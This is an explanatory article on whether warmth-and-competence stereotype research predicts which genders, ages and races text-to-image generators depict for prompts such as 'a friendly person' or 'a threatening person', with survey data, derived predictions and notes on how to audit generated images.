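# Do warmth and competence stereotypes predict whom text-to-image systems show as threatening or friendly?

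## What are the stereotype content model and an under-specified prompt?

The stereotype content model is a theory in social psychology which holds that stereotypes of social groups differ mainly along two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth is how well-intentioned a group seems, and covers friendliness and trustworthiness. Competence is how able the group seems to carry out its intentions. A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. A prompt such as "a friendly person" or "a threatening person" names a trait but no group, yet the picture usually shows someone of a visible age, gender and skin tone. Psychologists have spent decades measuring which traits people attach to which groups, so their theory may predict who appears.

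### Warmth and competence

In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002), Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues start from the idea that people meeting a stranger need to know what the stranger wants, for them or for their group, and how well the stranger could get it. People answer the first question by judging warmth and the second by judging competence. The paper's second study measured warmth with the words friendly, well-intentioned, trustworthy, warm, good-natured and sincere, and competence with the words competent, confident, capable, efficient, intelligent and skillful.

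Fiske and colleagues found that many groups have a mixed stereotype, high on warmth and low on competence or the reverse. This was true of about half of the 23 groups in their first study and about a third of the 24 in their second. Earlier psychologists, following Gordon Allport's work of the 1950s, had mostly treated prejudice as plain dislike, a single scale from good to bad, on which a group that people call friendly should also be one they call capable. If stereotypes have two dimensions, the prompts "a friendly person" and "a competent person" ought to bring up different people, rather than much the same people as a single scale would imply.

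The instructions asked raters to score each group from 1 to 5 based on how American society views it, rather than on their own opinion. This relieved some of the pressure on raters who did not want to look prejudiced. The model therefore describes a shared public image, which is arguably the right comparison for a machine that learned from public pictures and captions. Averaging the scores places each group as a point on a plane, and a cluster analysis (a procedure that sorts nearby points into bunches) shows which groups belong together. Nine samples, from Massachusetts students to retirees in Florida and Illinois, gave broadly similar results. Most of these raters were white Americans, but Abele, Ellemers and colleagues report in *Navigating the Social World* (2021) that later studies extended the findings to about 50 countries.

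In the stereotype content model, people judge a group's competence by its perceived status, assuming that groups with prestigious jobs and money have the ability to match. They see a group as cold and ill-intentioned if they think it competes with them, so that its gains are their losses. On the questionnaire, raters judged competition by whether special breaks or resources for a group would come at the expense of "people like me". Welfare recipients can therefore count as competitors, because raters may see them as drawing on shared funds.

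The evidence that a group's perceived status predicts its perceived competence is very strong. Across the groups in the first two studies, the two ratings correlated at 0.97 or 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. To test whether the two scales were measuring the same thing, Fiske and colleagues dropped education from the status scale, since it overlapped with "intelligent" on the competence scale, and the correlation stayed at 0.98. The link between competition and warmth is weaker. They correlated at −0.68 among the students in the first study, −0.53 among the other adults and −0.64 in the second study. Those figures also come from group averages, which smooth out disagreement among raters. Within a single rater's answers, competition and warmth correlated only weakly, averaging between −0.11 and −0.36 depending on the sample, while status and competence still correlated at 0.64 to 0.88.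 A group's social position is therefore a better guide to stereotypes about its competence than about its warmth, and "friendly" and "threatening" are mainly words about warmth.

Correlations do not show whether a group's perceived position shapes its stereotype or the reverse. W. W. Norton's *The Stereotype Content Model*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment in which participants read about an invented immigrant group. They rated the group as warm when its members came from a country with a cooperative reputation, and as competent when they had prospered in their country of origin. So changing a group's perceived position can change its stereotype, at least for a group people have no opinion about yet.

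### Four combinations, and what people feel and do

High and low on each dimension make four combinations. The theory gives each one a typical emotion and a typical kind of treatment.

| Stereotype | Perceived position | Example group | Typical emotion | Typical treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | High status, not competitive | Middle-class people | Admiration | Help and association |
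| Warm, not competent | Low status, not competitive | Elderly people | Pity | Help, but also neglect |
| Competent, not warm | High status, competitive | Rich people | Envy | Association, but also harassment |
| Neither warm nor competent | Low status, competitive | Homeless people | Contempt | Harassment and neglect |

The survey data on emotions only partly match the table. In the fourth study of Fiske and colleagues, 55 students rated the feelings that each group arouses, "as viewed by society", on a scale of 1 to 5. The warm but incompetent groups drew strong pity (3.66) and hardly any envy (1.03). The competent but cold groups drew the most envy of any cluster (2.58), but slightly more admiration than envy (2.82). The groups low on both dimensions drew the most contempt of any cluster (2.50), but much more pity than contempt (3.39), which the theory had not predicted.

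The last column of the table comes from *The BIAS Map* ("behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes"), in which Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2007) proposed that warmth governs active behaviour and competence governs passive behaviour. On this account, people go out of their way to help a group they see as warm and to harass one they see as cold. They associate with a group they see as competent, often because it is convenient, and ignore one they see as incompetent. Two correlational studies with 616 people, including a representative American sample, and two experiments with 350 supported this proposal. Emotions predicted the behavioural tendencies better than stereotypes did, and usually mediated the effect of stereotypes on those tendencies.

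Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008), in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, observe that people may treat groups with mixed stereotypes inconsistently. Older and disabled people may get too much help on one occasion and none on the next. Their example of an envied group is shopkeepers from a successful minority, whose neighbours buy from them in ordinary times but may loot their shops when order breaks down.

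Only the part of the theory about traits could apply directly to a generator's pictures, because a generator does not compete with anyone or feel emotions such as envy. The parts about emotions and behaviour apply to the people who look at the pictures.

### The ABC model

The first study to apply stereotype theory to image generators took its prompts from a rival to the stereotype content model, the ABC model (agency, beliefs and communion). In *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*, Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016) objected that earlier research had given raters a list of warmth and competence words, so the ratings could only produce a map of warmth and competence. To find out which dimensions people use when nobody suggests any, they asked people to judge how similar various groups are, without defining "similar", and then worked out which characteristics best accounted for the judgements.

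Seven studies with 4,451 participants pointed to two dimensions, agency, which here means socioeconomic success, and beliefs, which run from conservative to progressive. Communion, the quality of being trustworthy and likable, emerged from these two rather than as a separate dimension. Abele and colleagues, whose article brings proponents of both models together, explain that people see a group as communal when they think it resembles themselves in agency and beliefs. Two raters with opposite politics will therefore disagree about which groups are warm but agree about which are rich. Later researchers, including Abele and colleagues, nevertheless refer to three dimensions.

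Communion matches warmth closely, but agency matches competence less well. In the stereotype content model, competence means ability, and people infer it from status. The ABC model counts status and power as part of agency. In their 2008 chapter, Cuddy and colleagues also distinguish agency, which involves taking effective action, from competence, which a person can have without using it.

That first image study, *A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023), took its word list from the ABC model. Its communion words include "friendly", "trustworthy" and "sincere", which are also on the warmth scale of Fiske and colleagues, and "threatening", as the opposite of "benevolent". Its agency words are "powerful", "high-status", "dominating", "wealthy", "confident" and "competitive", with their opposites. Of these, only "confident" was on the competence scale in both of the first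 two studies by Fiske and colleagues, and the list includes neither "intelligent" nor "capable". Results for the communion words are therefore fairly direct evidence about warmth, while results for the agency words are better evidence of who looks rich or powerful than of who looks able.

### How a generator turns words into a picture

Fraser and colleagues tested DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which they describe as built with diffusion and related techniques. Developers of a diffusion system collect millions to billions of pictures from the web, along with the text that accompanied them. They add random speckle, called noise, to the pictures and train a neural network to remove it, using the text as a hint. Over many examples, the network's settings come to reflect which visual patterns go with which words.

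To make a new picture, the program runs the repair network on pure noise. An encoder first converts the prompt into numbers, so that phrases with similar uses get similar numbers. Some systems use CLIP for this, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The program then applies the repair network to the noise again and again. Each pass removes some of the noise and moves what is left towards pictures that fit the prompt. The early passes set the broad arrangement, such as where the head is, and the later ones fill in detail. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can produce a range of people. A stereotype shows up in the mix of people across many pictures, which can't be seen from a single portrait.

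The word "friendly" changes the program's numbers, which makes some faces more likely than others. The program never consults a definition of friendliness, and it can depict the literal sense of a word when another was intended. Fraser and colleagues replaced "cold", in the sense of unkind, with "unfriendly" because they found "cold" too ambiguous: it could produce a person who was physically freezing.

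Some generators don't rely on diffusion alone and predict a picture piece by piece, as a language model predicts the next word. They also learn from images paired with text, so they too can absorb regularities in those pairs. Developers may also change a system's behavior after training. For example, OpenAI extended DALL-E 2 to vary the people it drew when a prompt asked for a person without saying what kind.

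### What the prompt leaves open

"A friendly person" is an under-specified prompt because it leaves open visible features that the picture must show. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, point out that language is normally under-specified in this way. Any description of reasonable length omits most of what a picture of the scene would contain. A sentence about a monkey cutting a cake implies a knife without describing it. A sentence about a woman eating breakfast leaves open what she is eating, and what counts as breakfast depends on the country.

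Most of these gaps do no harm, since few people mind which knife the monkey has, but gaps about people can. A writer can say "a boss addressing workers" without giving anyone a gender, but a clear photograph of the boss's face will generally suggest one. The same is true of age and skin tone, which the word "friendly" doesn't specify either. Hutchinson and colleagues expect a system to fill such gaps using correlations in its training data. If the word "boss" mostly accompanied pictures of men, the boss will probably be a man. They argue for this in a position paper and did not measure what any system did.

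They also explain why an inoffensive prompt and an inoffensive image can be objectionable together. For example, a system that answers "an angry person" with a portrait of a Black woman may repeat the stereotype of the "angry Black woman".

Hutchinson and colleagues describe two ways to handle an under-specified prompt. The first, "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", is to make the picture as vague as the text. For example, the figure can face away from the viewer, or the system can draw a stick figure, which has no skin tone and need not have a gender. The second, "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", is to return a set of pictures that covers the possible readings, so that a request for a boss returns many different people. The researchers think the second approach is generally more practical, because much of what language leaves vague has no vague equivalent in an image. However, somebody has to decide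 how to measure diversity and which possibilities the set should cover. The two approaches can also be combined in a set with some varied faces and some obscured ones.

Few images left a person's gender, age or skin tone unclear. Fraser and colleagues had three annotators look for signs of each feature in every image. The share of images in which at least one annotator found no sign of a given feature was at most 11 percent for each of the three systems, and zero for gender in DALL-E 2. This was partly because the prompts asked for a portrait and the researchers steered the systems towards colour photographs. Since nearly every image made under those conditions shows a particular kind of person, the questions to examine are how varied those people are and whether the trait word changes the mix.

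In their surveys, Fiske and colleagues name a group, such as elderly people, and ask how friendly society thinks its members are. A trait prompt requires using the theory in reverse, because it names friendliness and leaves the person's age to the generator. Whom the generator draws does not follow automatically from the survey answers, since people may think of the elderly as friendly and still picture a thirty-year-old when they hear "a friendly person". The question is whether the stereotypes people report about groups nonetheless predict whom a generator draws as friendly and whom as threatening.

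## Which groups does the theory expect to look friendly or threatening?

If a generator follows human stereotypes, the people it draws as friendly should come more often from groups that survey respondents rate as warm. Most of the ratings come from two sets of American surveys. Fiske and colleagues published one set in 2002, using data collected by 2001. Their second study is the most useful here because it covers gender, race, age and disability together. Its 148 raters were all undergraduates at the University of Massachusetts, with an average age just under 20; 111 were women and 122 called themselves white. The sample is narrow, but the raters' own race and gender seem to have mattered little. When the researchers compared white women, white men and minority respondents in their three largest samples, only 8 percent of 280 tests showed a difference.

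The other set comes from the ABC model. *Good is generally more alike than bad in the information ecology* (Koch, 2016), a dissertation that includes the ABC studies, describes how 213 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, listed whatever social groups came to mind. Another 620 people, aged 35 on average, rated the 80 most frequently named groups from 0 to 100, with 22 to 27 people rating each trait. Koch asked how friendly or threatening the groups are, whereas Fiske and colleagues asked how society sees them, so Koch's raters had more reason to be polite. Disabled people were not among the 80 groups, so the ABC ratings give no prediction for them.

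### Where respondents place each group

For their second study, Fiske and colleagues published average scores only for clusters of groups, but they published the gap between competence and warmth for each group. A positive gap in the table below means that raters saw the group as more competent than warm.

| Group | Competence (cluster average, 1 to 5) | Warmth (cluster average, 1 to 5) | Group's own gap |
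|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4.29 | 3.23 | +1.09 |
| Asian people | 4.29 | 3.23 | +0.89 |
| White people | 3.78 | 3.79 | +0.48 |
| Women | 3.78 | 3.79 | −0.44 |
| Black people | 3.16 | 3.14 | +0.26 |
| Hispanic people | 3.16 | 3.14 | +0.01 |
| Young people | 3.16 | 3.14 | −0.02 |
| Elderly people | 2.28 | 3.73 | −1.29 |
| Disabled people | 2.28 | 3.73 | −1.23 |
| Poor people | 1.97 | 2.42 | −0.61 |

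Women belong to the only cluster that scored high on both warmth and competence, while men belong to a less warm cluster with rich people and professionals. Fiske and colleagues suspected that women scored well partly because three quarters of the raters were women and favoured their own group, but male and female raters placed women similarly. Fraser and colleagues cite a later study for the same pattern, *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model* (Nicolas, Bai and Fiske, 2022), which analysed what people write about groups in their own words.

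Not all women have this reputation for warmth. In the third study by Fiske and colleagues, which combined five samples from different parts of the country, housewives scored 3.94 on warmth and feminists only 2.75. They cite earlier research suggesting that people asked about "women" tend to think of traditional homemakers. The prediction that the word "friendly" will produce images of women may therefore hold best for a generator that usually shows women in traditional roles.

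Elderly people rate as warm in both sets of surveys. They scored 4.15 on warmth in the third study, the highest of any group, and Fraser and colleagues report that older people also rank above younger ones on communion in the ABC data. The two sets seem to conflict on the other dimension, because the elderly score low on competence but older people score high on agency. Both can be true, since a person can have money and position and still seem forgetful. So using "competent" in a prompt should produce fewer old faces, and using "powerful" should produce more.

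In the second study, disabled people were in the same cluster as elderly people. Students in the first study also rated disabled people as warm, but ratings from a small sample of 38 other adults grouped them with poor people. Poor people were in the coldest cluster, along with homeless people and welfare recipients, though raters scored even these groups higher on warmth than on competence.

The surveys disagree about Asian people. Fiske and colleagues describe the stereotype of Asian people as competent but cold. "Cold" is relative here, because the cluster's warmth rating of 3.23 is above the middle of the scale and slightly above that of the cluster containing Hispanic people. In the ABC data, according to Fraser and colleagues, Asian, Indian, Latino and Hispanic people are all on the positive side of communion.

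Some sources place immigrants on the map of warmth and competence, but there are few ratings of them. KNOMAD's *Stereotyping Immigrants Inequality & Conflict* (2017), a presentation from a World Bank migration programme, puts them with poor and homeless people, low in both warmth and competence. In-Mind's *Social Judgment*, an article in an online psychology magazine, lists undocumented migrants among the outgroups in American society, alongside welfare recipients and drug addicts. The most similar group in the 2002 surveys is migrant workers. Students placed them in the middle of the map, while the other adults placed them with the poor.

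The groups differ less in warmth than in competence. In the second study, the gap between the highest and lowest clusters was 1.37 points on warmth and 2.32 on competence. Koch's ratings also suggest that "friendly" does little to distinguish groups. Of the 24 traits, it varied least from group to group, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 8.4 points, compared with 11.2 for "threatening" against "benevolent" and 17.0 for "poor" against "wealthy". Koch dropped "friendly" from the final communion scale because it did not clearly fit a single dimension. If a generator matched human opinion, its mix of people should therefore change less for "friendly" than for "wealthy".

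### Black people as a whole and by social class

Black people as a whole were rated almost exactly in the middle for both warmth and competence. This puzzled Fiske and colleagues, who had seen the same result in preliminary work. When they asked 54 people which groups have very low status in American society, 57 percent named Black people, so the theory would have predicted a lower competence rating.

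They suspected that raters were averaging two stereotypes, so in their first study they asked about "Black professionals" and "poor Blacks" instead. Students placed Black professionals with rich people and Asian people, in a cluster averaging 4.04 on competence and 3.12 on warmth. They placed poor Black people with poor white people and welfare recipients, in a cluster averaging 2.29 on competence and 2.66 on warmth.

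The averaging explanation fits the competence scores well and the warmth scores less well. For competence, the midpoint between the two clusters is 3.17, and the cluster containing Black people as a whole scored 3.16 in the second study. For warmth, the midpoint is 2.89, and that cluster scored 3.14. The check is rough because it uses averages for whole clusters, and the two studies had different raters and slightly different scales. Still, it suggests that class divides the stereotype of Black people mainly on competence, while "friendly" and "threatening" are mainly about warmth.

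Fiske and colleagues say poor Black people are seen as incompetent and not warm when discussing the first study, but as incompetent and warm at the end of the article. The ratings support the first description, because no cluster was rated colder than theirs. The second may reflect the students' ratings, which were half a point higher for poor Black people on warmth than on competence. But the students rated poor white people, who were in the same cluster, the same way. Respondents made no clear distinction by race among poor people, so a theory built on these ratings would predict that ragged clothes matter more than skin tone.

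The ABC data and the second study by Fiske and colleagues both predict that "friendly" will favour white people over Black people, at least when the picture gives no sign of class. Fraser and colleagues report that white people score higher on communion than Black people in the ABC data. In the Fiske study, white people are in a cluster averaging 3.79 on warmth, and Black people are in one averaging 3.14.

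Neither source supports a rule that darker skin means less warmth, although Fraser and colleagues did predict darker skin for low-communion words. Indian and Latino people, many of whom have darker skin than most white people, have positive communion scores in the ABC data. In the 2002 data, Black people are rated no colder than Hispanic people or young people, since all three are in the same cluster. So those ratings give no particular reason to expect "threatening" to produce Black faces.

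A stereotype about some Black subgroups does give such a reason. Fiske and colleagues mention earlier research in which people associated these subgroups with hostility and aggression, and suggest that this may apply mainly to "criminal or militant" Black people, but they never asked raters about such a subgroup. If the word "threatening" makes people think of a criminal, and they picture that criminal as Black, a generator trained on their pictures and captions could draw many Black men for that word. It would then reproduce a real stereotype that is largely absent from the group ratings.

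### What "threatening" means

Fiske and colleagues write that a group's intentions matter only when it can carry them out, and that warm but incompetent groups seem neither willing nor able to do harm. This suggests that the people who seem most threatening should be those stereotyped as both cold (hostile in intent) and competent (able to act on that intent). Their article describes Jewish people, Asian people and successful women as targets of this kind of prejudice, and notes that a belief in Jewish cleverness has contributed to conspiracy theories and extreme violence.

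The threat in these examples is mostly rivalry over jobs, money or influence. In *Forecasting the Primary Dimension of Social Perception*, Kervyn, Fiske and Yzerbyt (2015) responded to critics who doubted that competition predicted warmth. They widened the idea of competition to cover realistic threats, to resources and power, and symbolic threats, to values and culture. The two together predicted how warm a group seems. This helps explain why a group can seem cold without competing for anyone's job, for instance because its religion or way of life seems to challenge the majority's.

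Neither kind of threat has to look menacing. A taxpayer may see welfare recipients as a realistic threat without fearing them. The prompt "a threatening person" more naturally suggests someone who might attack, so even a correct theory of intergroup threat could fail to predict the picture.

In the third study by Fiske and colleagues, rich people and welfare recipients scored almost equally low on warmth (2.48 and 2.42) but very differently on competence (4.34 and 1.86). If competence adds to threat, rich people should look much more threatening than welfare recipients. If low warmth is enough, the two groups should look about equally threatening.

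Koch's raters judged "threatening" directly. They also rated competence, skill and intelligence, but Koch left those traits out of the final agency scale, which is mainly about power, wealth and status. Across the 80 groups, the scale from "threatening" to "benevolent" correlated at 0.91 with communion and only 0.17 with agency. More powerful groups therefore seemed very slightly more benevolent, which is the opposite of what we would expect if power added to threat. Groups in the middle of the agency scale also tended to seem more communal than groups at the high end, such as managers and rich people, or the low end, such as homeless people and drug users. A generator that followed these ratings might show both rich people and homeless people as threatening, but few of the groups in between.

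Two details in the surveys by Fiske and colleagues also count against the idea that a group must seem competent to seem threatening. The coldest group they asked about was drug dealers, who scored 1.45 on warmth and only 2.31 on competence. The researchers left this group out of the main analysis because its warmth was so far below everyone else's. They also asked which emotions each group arouses, and the answers for "fearful" did not fit consistently with any of the four emotions in the theory. Answers for "uneasy" were grouped with contempt, which was strongest towards the poor and homeless. So the theory does not clearly account for fear of an attacker, although it does cover envy of a rival.

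The ratings suggest that low warmth can make a group seem threatening whether or not it also seems competent. But the theory's reasoning implies that cold groups are more threatening when they seem competent, so it remains unclear whether rich or poor people should look more threatening.

### The faces people picture

Surveys collect opinions about group names, whereas a generator has to produce a face. Psychologists can reconstruct the face people imagine for a group with a method called reverse correlation. They make many versions of one photograph of a face, each with a different pattern of random noise, and show participants two at a time. Participants choose the version that looks more like, say, a manager. Averaging the patterns they chose gives a blurred portrait of the manager they imagine.

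In *Warmth and Competence in Your Face!* (2013), Imhoff and colleagues used this method for managers, who are stereotyped as competent but cold, and male nursery teachers, who are stereotyped as warm but incompetent. Other people, who did not know what the study was about, judged the resulting nursery teacher's face to be warmer and less competent than the manager's. Stereotypes about both warmth and competence therefore affect the faces people imagine, which makes it more plausible that they would also affect generated portraits.

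This method is of limited use here because every version starts from the same photograph, so participants can make a face softer or sterner but can do little to change its sex, age or race. Participants also started from a group, as in the surveys, rather than a trait.

Research on how people judge faces is more informative about threat. Koch notes that it has found three basic dimensions: trustworthiness, dominance and youthfulness. In a 2008 study that Koch cites, Oosterhof and Todorov could reproduce judgements of threat by combining trustworthiness and dominance, with a threatening face looking both untrustworthy and dominant. The power that matters here is largely physical strength, whereas the competence scale measures traits such as intelligence and efficiency. We would therefore expect threatening people to be shown as men more than women and as young more than old, but we have no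 reason to expect them to look clever.

### From ratings to predictions

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a probability, shows how to turn opinions about groups into a prediction about a trait word:

odds of a woman given "friendly" = odds of a woman with no trait word × (share of women seen as friendly ÷ share of men seen as friendly)

Suppose a generator draws 40 women and 60 men for every hundred requests for "a person". This mix is the baseline, because the prompt has no trait word. Suppose also that people see 60 percent of women and 50 percent of men as friendly. The ratio of these percentages is 1.2, so the odds rise from 40:60 to 48:60, and women make up 44 percent of the friendly people. Even with the stereotype's full effect, most of the pictures still show men. The theory therefore predicts a change from the baseline, not which group will be in the majority. The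 survey ratings are averages on a scale and cannot be used as percentages in the formula, so they predict the direction of a change better than its size.

In the table below, "higher" and "lower" mean that a group's share of the pictures is above or below the baseline. A prediction is firm if the available ratings agree on its direction for the group as a whole. It is contested if the ratings disagree, if they show only a small difference or conflict between subgroups, or if the answer depends on what "threatening" means. For white and Black people, the firm predictions under "friendly" compare the two groups with each other rather than with the baseline.

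The predictions for gender and age are the safest for "threatening", because warmth and physical strength both support them. The prediction that "competent" favours men is weaker. Women's cluster was only half a point below men's in competence around 2000, and a modest change in opinion since then could have closed the gap. Predictions about immigrants and poor people are hard to check, since a portrait can only hint at legal status or income through clothing and setting.

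| Group | "Friendly" | "Threatening" | "Competent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Higher (firm) | Lower (firm) | Lower (contested) |
| Men | Lower (firm) | Higher (firm) | Higher (contested) |
| Older people | Higher (firm) | Lower (firm) | Lower (firm) |
| Younger people | Lower (firm) | Higher (firm) | Little change (contested) |
| White people | Higher (firm) | Lower (contested) | Higher (firm) |
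| Black people | Lower (firm) | Higher (contested) | Lower (contested) |
| Asian people | Lower (contested) | Higher (contested) | Higher (firm) |
| Hispanic people | Little change (contested) | Little change (contested) | Lower (contested) |
| Immigrants | Lower (contested) | Higher (contested) | Lower (contested) |
| Poor people | Lower (firm) | Higher (contested) | Lower (firm) |
| Rich people | Lower (firm) | Higher (contested) | Higher (firm) |
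| Disabled people | Higher (contested) | Lower (contested) | Lower (firm) |

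## How can the prediction be tested on generated images?

Survey ratings describe how people see each group, but an audit of an image generator can only count how often each group appears when the prompt includes a word such as "threatening" or "friendly". These counts can be misleading even if the generator follows the ratings exactly, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose that for "a person" a generator draws group A 90 percent of the time and group B 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that 10 percent of its pictures of A and 20 percent of its pictures of B fit the word "threatening", and that "a threatening person" produces only pictures that fit. For every 1,000 pictures of "a person", the numbers work out like this:

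| Pictures | Group A | Group B | B's share | Odds of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ("a person") | 900 | 100 | 10% | 1 to 9 |
| Fit "threatening" | 90 | 20 | 18% | 2 to 9 |
| Do not fit "threatening" | 810 | 80 | 9% | 0.9 to 9 |

A member of B is twice as likely as a member of A to fit the word, yet more than four in five of the threatening people belong to A. The odds that a pictured person belongs to B are 1 to 9 without the trait word and 2 to 9 with it, an odds ratio of 2. The generator therefore links threat with B, although the threatening pictures could suggest a link with A if viewed without the baseline.

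Under Bayes' rule, the odds ratio is 20 ÷ 10, or 2, however common B is in the baseline. But the change in B's share depends heavily on its baseline share. An odds ratio of 2 raises a group's share from 50 to 67 percent, but from 1 percent to only 2 percent.

A second comparison is with the opposite word. If the generator drew its pictures for "a friendly person" from those that do not fit "threatening", B would make up 9 percent of the friendly people, and the odds ratio between the two words would be 2.25. Real generators may be less consistent than this one, because their mixes for different prompts need not fit together, but the same comparisons work for them.

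Many audits measure fairness in reasonable ways that can't test the stereotype content model. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) reviews more than 20 evaluations and defines one kind of bias as a failure to produce women and men with equal probability when the prompt is gender-neutral. Some of the audits it reviews compare the images with employment statistics instead. If a generator drew 90 percent men for both "friendly" and "threatening", its output would be far from equal, but it wouldn't be evidence that the generator links either gender with warmth.

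### Direction and representativeness

The two comparisons measure what psychologists call direction and representativeness. Direction is whether people associate a group with the high or the low end of a dimension. Representativeness is how strongly they associate the group with that dimension, regardless of which end. Nicolas and colleagues measured representativeness by asking people to list the characteristics that came to mind for a group and counting how many concerned each dimension. Respondents rated doctors and nurses as similarly warm and similarly competent, so the two groups have the same direction. But their lists for doctors were mostly about competence, while their lists for nurses were mostly about warmth.

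Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, found the same separation between direction and representativeness in two language models, GPT-3.5 and SBERT. Direction accounted for only 3 to 6 percent of the variation in representativeness across social categories. Both models handle text, so the result makes a similar separation in image generators plausible but doesn't show that it exists.

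Comparing "friendly" with "threatening" could miss a real association. Nicolas and colleagues found that Black and Asian people received similar, middling ratings on both dimensions, but that warmth was more representative of stereotypes about Black people. A generator with the same pattern might draw Black people for 10 percent of "a person" prompts and 15 percent of both "friendly" and "threatening" ones. Comparing the two words would then show no difference, and the increase would appear only when each was compared with the "a person" baseline.

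Comparing a word only with the baseline can also mislead. Suppose women make up 40 percent of the pictures for "a person", 30 percent for "friendly" and 15 percent for "threatening". "Friendly" seems to favour men when compared with the baseline, but it favours women when compared with "threatening", as predicted. Perhaps any adjective makes this generator draw more men, and "friendly" does so less than most. The difference between the opposite words measures direction, and the change they share may reflect representativeness. To find out whether that shared change is related to warmth, a researcher would need to check whether words from another dimension, such as "wealthy" and "poor", also produce it.

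Fraser and colleagues applied both ideas to images. They tested direction by comparing the images for words at opposite ends of each dimension, and they attributed a surplus of one group at both ends to representativeness. For example, DALL-E 2 drew more men than women at both ends of all three dimensions. But it also drew mostly men for "a person", so this surplus may only reflect its default.

### What generators draw by default

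In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) measured the defaults of two commercial image generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as of late January 2026. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestri generated 400 images per prompt from each system with default settings, 3,200 in all, and used software to estimate the gender, race and age of the person in each image.

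The software labelled 96.4 percent of the people white (95.9 percent for Gemini and 96.9 percent for GPT). It labelled no one Black or Asian in Gemini's 1,600 images, and it labelled 38 people Black and 6 Asian in GPT's. By default, Gemini mostly showed women (93.7 percent) and GPT mostly showed men (70.6 percent). Most of the people looked like young adults, with an average apparent age of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT.

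| Prompt | Women, Gemini | Women, GPT | Mean skin tone, Gemini | Mean skin tone, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% | 4.16 | 3.50 |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% | 5.14 | 3.52 |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% | 4.46 | 3.85 |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% | 4.49 | 3.42 |

The skin tones in this table are on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

GPT drew almost no women for "a human being" and a large majority of women for "someone", although most people would regard the two prompts as interchangeable. The right baseline for "a friendly person" is therefore "a person". If an auditor used "a human being" instead, "friendly" would seem to have a large effect on gender even if it had none.

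These defaults also limit what an audit can detect. The theory predicts more white people for "friendly", but a white share of 96.4 percent can rise by at most 3.6 points. Doubling the odds of a white person would raise it to 98.2 percent. To detect that doubling reliably, a researcher would need roughly 1,300 images per prompt, compared with about 130 if the baseline were 50 percent. Finding no increase in white faces under "friendly" would therefore be weak evidence about whether these systems link whiteness with warmth.

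A decrease is easier to see, so the prediction that "threatening" produces more Black people can still be tested on such systems. Gemini poses a further difficulty, because an odds ratio is undefined when the baseline contains nobody from the group. Even zero in 1,600 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2 percent. Gender has the same problem, since "friendly" can hardly increase the share of women in Gemini's pictures of "a person" but could increase it much more in GPT's.

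Other generators leave more room for a prompt to change who appears. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 faces per prompt from each of eight publicly available systems, four Western and four Chinese. They used one prompt with no emotion and six that named one, such as "happy" or "disgusted", for 56,000 faces in all. With the no-emotion prompt, the share of women ranged from 3 percent in Proteus to 95 percent in SANA, and the share of Black people from zero to 20 percent. White people made up 49.0 percent on average, and the word "disgusted" raised this to 81.4 percent, which implies an odds ratio of about 4.6. The same odds ratio would raise a baseline of 96.4 percent only to 99.2 percent, a change an audit could easily overlook.

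A baseline also applies only to the version of the system it was measured on. *DefaultShift* (2026) compared faster versions of image generators with the originals, using 32 prompts about occupations. It measured the difference in the mix of skin tones on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). After an adjustment, the difference was 0.111 for the Turbo version and 0.016 for the Lightning version, the latter too small to distinguish from no change. The language of the prompt can matter even more. Wei and colleagues found that Kolors, a Chinese system, drew 46 percent women for an English prompt and 0.3 percent for a gender-neutral Chinese one.

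### Gender, race and skin tone in a picture

A generated person has no real identity to check a label against, so researchers can record only perceived gender, age and skin tone. Some of the evaluations that Wu and colleagues review use software trained to classify faces, and some ask a visual question-answering program questions such as "What is the gender of the person?" Others use CLIP to test whether a picture is closer to "a photo of a woman" or "a photo of a man", which is circular if the generator relies on CLIP. A few use human annotators. Most of these evaluations allow only two genders, so an androgynous face must be labeled as one or the other, but Fraser and colleagues let their annotators choose "gender neutral".

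The prediction is harder to test for race, because the surveys ask about racial groups while many image studies measure skin colour. Balestri used three skin-tone scales. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types and was first used to classify how skin reacts to the sun in mostly white populations, so it distinguishes darker tones poorly. The Monk scale has ten tones and was designed to cover the world's range of skin tones more evenly. The PERLA scale has eleven tones, with higher numbers for lighter skin.

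Race labels and skin tone can lead to different conclusions about the same pictures. Gemini and GPT drew almost equal shares of people labeled white. But 71 percent of the people Gemini drew for "a person" had Fitzpatrick types III or IV, which are medium tones, while 94 percent of GPT's had types I or II, the two lightest. Auditors who used only race labels would miss this difference, and those who used only skin tone might mistake it for a difference in race.

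Balestri suggests that make-up explains part of it. Both systems often showed women with blush and warm-toned cosmetics, which the software measured as darker skin, and Gemini drew mostly women. Make-up probably isn't the whole explanation, because Gemini drew about 99 percent women for both "a person" and "someone", yet the average Monk tone was 5.14 for the first and 4.49 for the second. Still, a word that produces more images of women could seem to darken skin only because more of the images show make-up.

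Lighting causes a similar error. Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background changed apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. This is a particular risk with trait words, because if "threatening" produces dimly lit portraits and "friendly" produces brightly lit ones, the same face will measure darker under "threatening".

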